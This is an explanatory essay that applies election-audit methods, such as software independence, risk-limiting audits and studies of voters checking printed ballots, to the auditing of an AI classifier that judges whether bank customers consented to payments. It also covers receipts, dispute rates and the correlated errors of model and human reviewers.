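Election officials have had this problem with optical scanners for decades. A scanner only reads the marks on paper ballots, but its readings determine the count. It may read a faint mark as a blank, or a spot where the voter rested the pen as a second vote.

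*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an unnoticed software fault can't change the result in a way that nobody could detect. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only electronically fails this standard because, if it saves the wrong vote, officials have nothing to compare it with. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the ballots by hand. If the ballots can also be used to correct the result without a new election, the system is strongly software-independent.

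Rivest and Wack advised against accepting a second electronic record from another company in place of paper, since both records would still depend on software. For consent, the user's stored reply is better evidence than a second classifier's label because it was written before any model interpreted it. But the stored reply also depends on software, so the user's own copy matters.

#### Risk-limiting audits

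Paper is useful only if somebody examines it. In a risk-limiting audit, a method that the statistician Philip Stark developed, people read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a version that compares the machine's reading of each sampled ballot with a person's:

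1. Officials check that the ballots are intact and list how many are in each batch.
2. They set the rules for interpreting marks before the audit starts.
3. They create a random starting number, for example by rolling dice, and a public formula turns it into a list of ballots that anyone can verify.
4. People read those ballots and compare their readings with the machine's.
5. If there are few enough discrepancies, the audit stops. Otherwise it continues, if necessary until people have counted every ballot, and that count replaces the machine's.

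Suppose the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, out of 10,000 ballots. The margin, m, is 500/10,000, or 5%. With a 10% risk limit, the audit can stop after 4.8/m = 96 ballots if every reading matches.

The reasoning resembles the bank's sampling calculation. Counting one of the runner-up's votes for the winner changes the gap by two, so hiding a tie or a loss would take at least 250 such errors. The chance that 96 random ballots include none of them is 0.975⁹⁶, or about 9%. Hiding the result with smaller errors, such as counting a blank as a vote for the winner, would take more of them, so they would be easier to find. Each smaller error found adds 28 ballots to the required sample, and each vote found to have been given to the wrong candidate adds 140.

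Merced County, California, used this method for its 2011 mayoral election. Four people each contributed two digits to the starting number, and auditors read 198 of the 7,120 ballots. All 198 matched the readings the county had posted online beforehand.

If a machine can't report how it read each ballot, officials can use a version of the audit that looks only at the sampled votes. For a winner with a reported 60%, they start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else, and stop once the score exceeds 9.9. If the score falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots. This audit takes 120 ballots on average if the reported 60% is correct, but 3,860 for a winner with 52%.

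### What carries over to consent

The bank can copy most of this procedure. It can number its requests so that missing records are easy to spot, publish hashes of the labels before anyone draws the sample, and write down in advance how auditors should classify "go on then".

The bank's audit can't rely on a margin of victory, as an election audit does. An election has one result, which can survive a few misread ballots, so 96 matching ballots are good evidence for the winner. Each of the bank's payments has its own result, so 96 correct labels can't show that the 97th is correct. A sample can only put a likely upper limit on the error rate or trigger a full review, which may come too late to recover the money.

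A customer may type "pay it" and then "wait", whereas a vote is final once cast. The record therefore has to include everything the customer wrote before the payment went through, and any later attempt to cancel.

Speech is also difficult to audit because software makes the transcript of a phone call, whereas a voter who fills in a paper ballot makes the record personally. Appel, DeMillo and Stark object to touchscreen machines that print completed ballots for a similar reason in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (2020). If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, an audit of the paper will confirm the wrong vote.

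A voter who notices that a voting machine recorded the wrong name can't prove which name they touched. Appel and colleagues call a system contestable if it can always produce public evidence when a fault has changed the result. They call it defensible if officials can produce public evidence that a correct result is correct. A bank needs both properties, but its evidence has to stay private because conversations about money are too sensitive to publish. Customers need their own signed copy of what they said to prove a misreading, and the bank needs the full record to answer a customer who falsely denies having said yes. The bank can also ask customers what they meant, whereas election officials can't ask an anonymous voter what a mark meant.

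### Receipts and disputes

The bank can have customers check its labels by sending a receipt after each payment. A receipt is more useful when it quotes the customer's reply, shows that the bank took it as approval and includes a way to object, rather than only confirming that the customer paid £904.

If users are shown how a model interpreted their consent, most probably won't check it carefully. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues ran a realistic mock polling place where machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked at the printout and only 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. Spoken reminders after voting raised detection to 14% on average. When participants also had a written list of candidates to vote for, 73% of those who followed it reported the error.

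*Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) shows that people can detect changes when they are required to look for them. Its participants made only four mistakes across 1,440 contests. Bernhard and colleagues' results with a written list suggest that people check better when they have something to compare against, which is a reason for the receipt to show the reply beside the payment.

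If customers reported wrong payments as rarely as the unprompted voters reported errors, 100 wrong payments would lead to about seven disputes. Some customers would also dispute payments that they had approved. Reversals, where customers cancel a payment soon after the label, are a faster signal but include people who changed their minds. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) similarly notes that some voters always ask for a fresh ballot, so only a rise above the usual rate is informative. If reversals jump from 0.5% to 0.8% after a model update, the bank should look at the new version's labels.

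Dispute counts also underrepresent errors affecting customers who rarely check their accounts. Suppose 50 wrong payments affect customers who check daily, and half of them complain. Another 100 affect customers who rarely check, and a tenth of them complain. The bank receives 25 disputes from the first group and ten from the second, although the second group had twice as many errors. If the classifier then stopped making errors for the first group only, disputes would fall from 35 to ten, but 100 of the 150 wrong payments would remain.

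Random audits can correct for errors that customers don't dispute. If auditors find 20 wrong payments and customers had disputed three of them, customers dispute about 15% of errors. With so few cases, the true share could be from 5% to 36%, but even at 36%, most errors would go undisputed.

### Who should audit?

A language model could read every record cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different type of model may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge, including ones from different companies.

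The sampling formula is too optimistic when the auditing model shares the classifier's mistakes, because it assumes that each failure to recognise an error is independent. If both models take "sounds fine" for consent, the auditing model will miss every such error, however many records it reads.

Human reviewers are less likely to share the classifier's biases, but they miss a lot too. Dai and colleagues asked people and models to spot single changes in agents' records. Three people read each record, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. One of the models flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. Judging a short reply is easier than finding a subtle change in a technical log, but reviewers of replies also get tired, as Anthropic's testers apparently did when approving commands.

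The bank can test its reviewers by secretly including replies it knows are mislabelled. If they catch 35 of 50, they recognise about 70% of such errors. They should read each reply before seeing the classifier's label, so that the label doesn't sway them. A model from another developer can flag suspicious labels for them, but they also need to check a random sample of unflagged labels, because errors that both models make won't be flagged.

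Like the independent verifiers of telephone orders, auditors should not earn more for a favourable result, and the bank should not choose which records they see. Zhao advises auditors to agree with the operator beforehand on what would settle a claim, and to answer "undecidable" and name the missing record when the evidence is insufficient. If the bank claims that customers approve every payment, one payment shown to lack approval disproves the claim, but a random sample with no exceptions can't prove it, because the unchecked payments may include one.
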